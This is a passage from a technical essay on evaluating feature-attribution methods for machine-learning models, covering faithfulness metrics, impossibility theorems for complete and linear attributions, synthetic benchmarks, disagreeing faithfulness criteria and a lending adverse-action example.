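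Suppose we try to keep the inputs realistic by replacing each feature with its expected value given the other. People with a debt of 2 have an average income of 1.6, and people with an income of 0.5 have an average debt of 0.4. The falls become −2.2 for income and −1.6 for debt, and the correlation is −1, so the same attributions for the same model go from a perfect score to the worst possible one. With only two groups, the correlation can't take any value between 1 and −1. With more features, the change would usually be less extreme. Both replacements are reasonable, but the first compares the applicant with the average person, and the second compares each feature with what is typical given the rest.

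Faithfulness correlation also does not depend on the scale of the attributions. Path-sampled integrated gradients gave the applicant at (1, 1) attributions of 1 and −0.5, half the values from ordinary integrated gradients, yet each set has a faithfulness correlation of 1. Infidelity penalises the halved values because it is a squared error.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start with someone who wants to know how a model responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value and the others stay fixed. This person has to decide between two candidate answers, g₀ and g₁, from the attribution alone. For instance, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁.

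Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing g₀, in the worst case over all models that behave like g₀. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for g₁. The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear, and any rule for turning attributions into decisions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does just as well. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear in this sense.

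The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature more than δ away from the input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either candidate behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

A model with one feature shows why it holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

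f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 1, f is rising with a gradient of 1, and g is falling with a gradient of −1. In general, we can fix a model's behaviour near the input and still make a complete method produce any attribution we like by changing the function elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, which is close to the gradient's definition.

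This is a worst-case result about all models in a class, including many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For the family axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, and under a condition on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the derivative between 25% and 50% of the time.

The results above don't require correlated features, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a complementary result in which correlation causes the problem. If there is one group of correlated features, scores for single features fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups can succeed.

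Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

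The first of these tasks puts integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers took a higher attribution to mean that raising the feature would increase the output. But in the lender's model, someone whose income is 1 below average gets an attribution of −2 for income, although earning more would raise their score. With the average as the baseline, this mistake affects about half of all cases even for a linear model. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline would correct it. A baseline of minimum values also avoids it, because no feature can be below its minimum, and this may be why integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline. The theorem is unaffected, since it covers every way of interpreting the attributions. The experiment also reflects practice, because some published applications interpret attributions the same way.

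Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a network is sensitive to a watermark, one can change the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how steeply the network's output can change, one can calculate how many queries are enough. In their example, a 90% chance of detecting a small effect requires roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

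Direct queries have an advantage when inputs are correlated, because the user must say what happens to the other features. Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) repays one unit of debt. The lender queries the model at (1, 0) if income would stay the same, and at (0.2, 0) if income would fall by 0.8.

### Data with known answers

Another approach is to generate the data from a formula, so that the correct attributions are known. The benchmarks with planted suppressors and the causal benchmark of Michiels and colleagues do this, but they define "correct" differently.

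Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features, of which five or six mattered. On the linear task, the average rank correlation with the correct attributions was 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for gradient times input. On the two non-linear tasks, the methods scored nearly the same, at about 0.40 and 0.43. Their scores were also close on two real datasets, where Katakam had to use ROAR. This suggests that integrating along a path added little in these settings. However, Katakam didn't test plain gradients or vary the correlation between features.

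Integrated gradients is exact for linear models, but its score of 0.56 on a linear task was measured against the formula behind the data, not against the trained network. To pick the class with the highest score, a network only needs to learn the differences between the scores, so its score for any one class may not follow the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises the same problem for artificial data in general and argues for testing explanations on hand-built models, whose behaviour is known.

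Correlation makes this mismatch worse. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) varies the correlation within groups of five features from 0 to 0.95, but it tests SHAP on tree-based models, not gradients. It defines the correct answer as an equal share for every feature in a group, and acknowledges that this is a choice. If a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation that credits only that feature is also legitimate. If the lender's outcomes depended equally on income and debt, the attributions (1, 0) for the model x₁ would get a lower score on this benchmark, although they describe the model exactly.

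### Choosing between tests that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these criteria, sufficiency, requires the output to stay high when only a selected set of features remains. Another, comprehensiveness, requires the output to fall when those features are removed.

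When inputs are redundant, an explanation can easily score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Suppose an alarm outputs the higher of two smoke sensors' readings, and both read 1. An explanation that names only the first sensor is perfectly sufficient, because the output stays at 1 if the second reading is set to zero. But the output also stays at 1 if the first reading is set to zero instead, so the explanation scores no better on comprehensiveness than one that names an irrelevant feature.

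Shanklin and colleagues break eight criteria into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that researchers have been measuring different quantities, rather than one quantity with more or less error. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but a list of numbers can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking, or a set of features that is enough to produce the output. The intended use has to determine which reading applies. Their framework covers tests of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR.

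Their case study is about lending. US creditors who refuse an application must state the principal reasons, and official guidance says that the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". If the lender uses the model x₁, which doesn't score debt, the notice can't name debt. Conditional Shapley values would then be the wrong basis for the notice, because they give debt 0.4 of the attribution for the applicant at (1, 1).

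The guidance does not specify a comparison group, but gives two acceptable examples: the average of all applicants and the average of those at or just above the passing score. Suppose the lender uses 2x₁ − x₂ with a passing score of 1, and refuses someone with an income of −0.5 and a debt of 1.5. Compared with all applicants, this person loses 1 point for income and 1.5 for debt, so debt is the main reason. Applicants who score exactly 1 have an average income of 0.67 and an average debt of 0.33. Compared with them, the person loses 2.33 points for income and 1.17 for debt, so income is the main reason.
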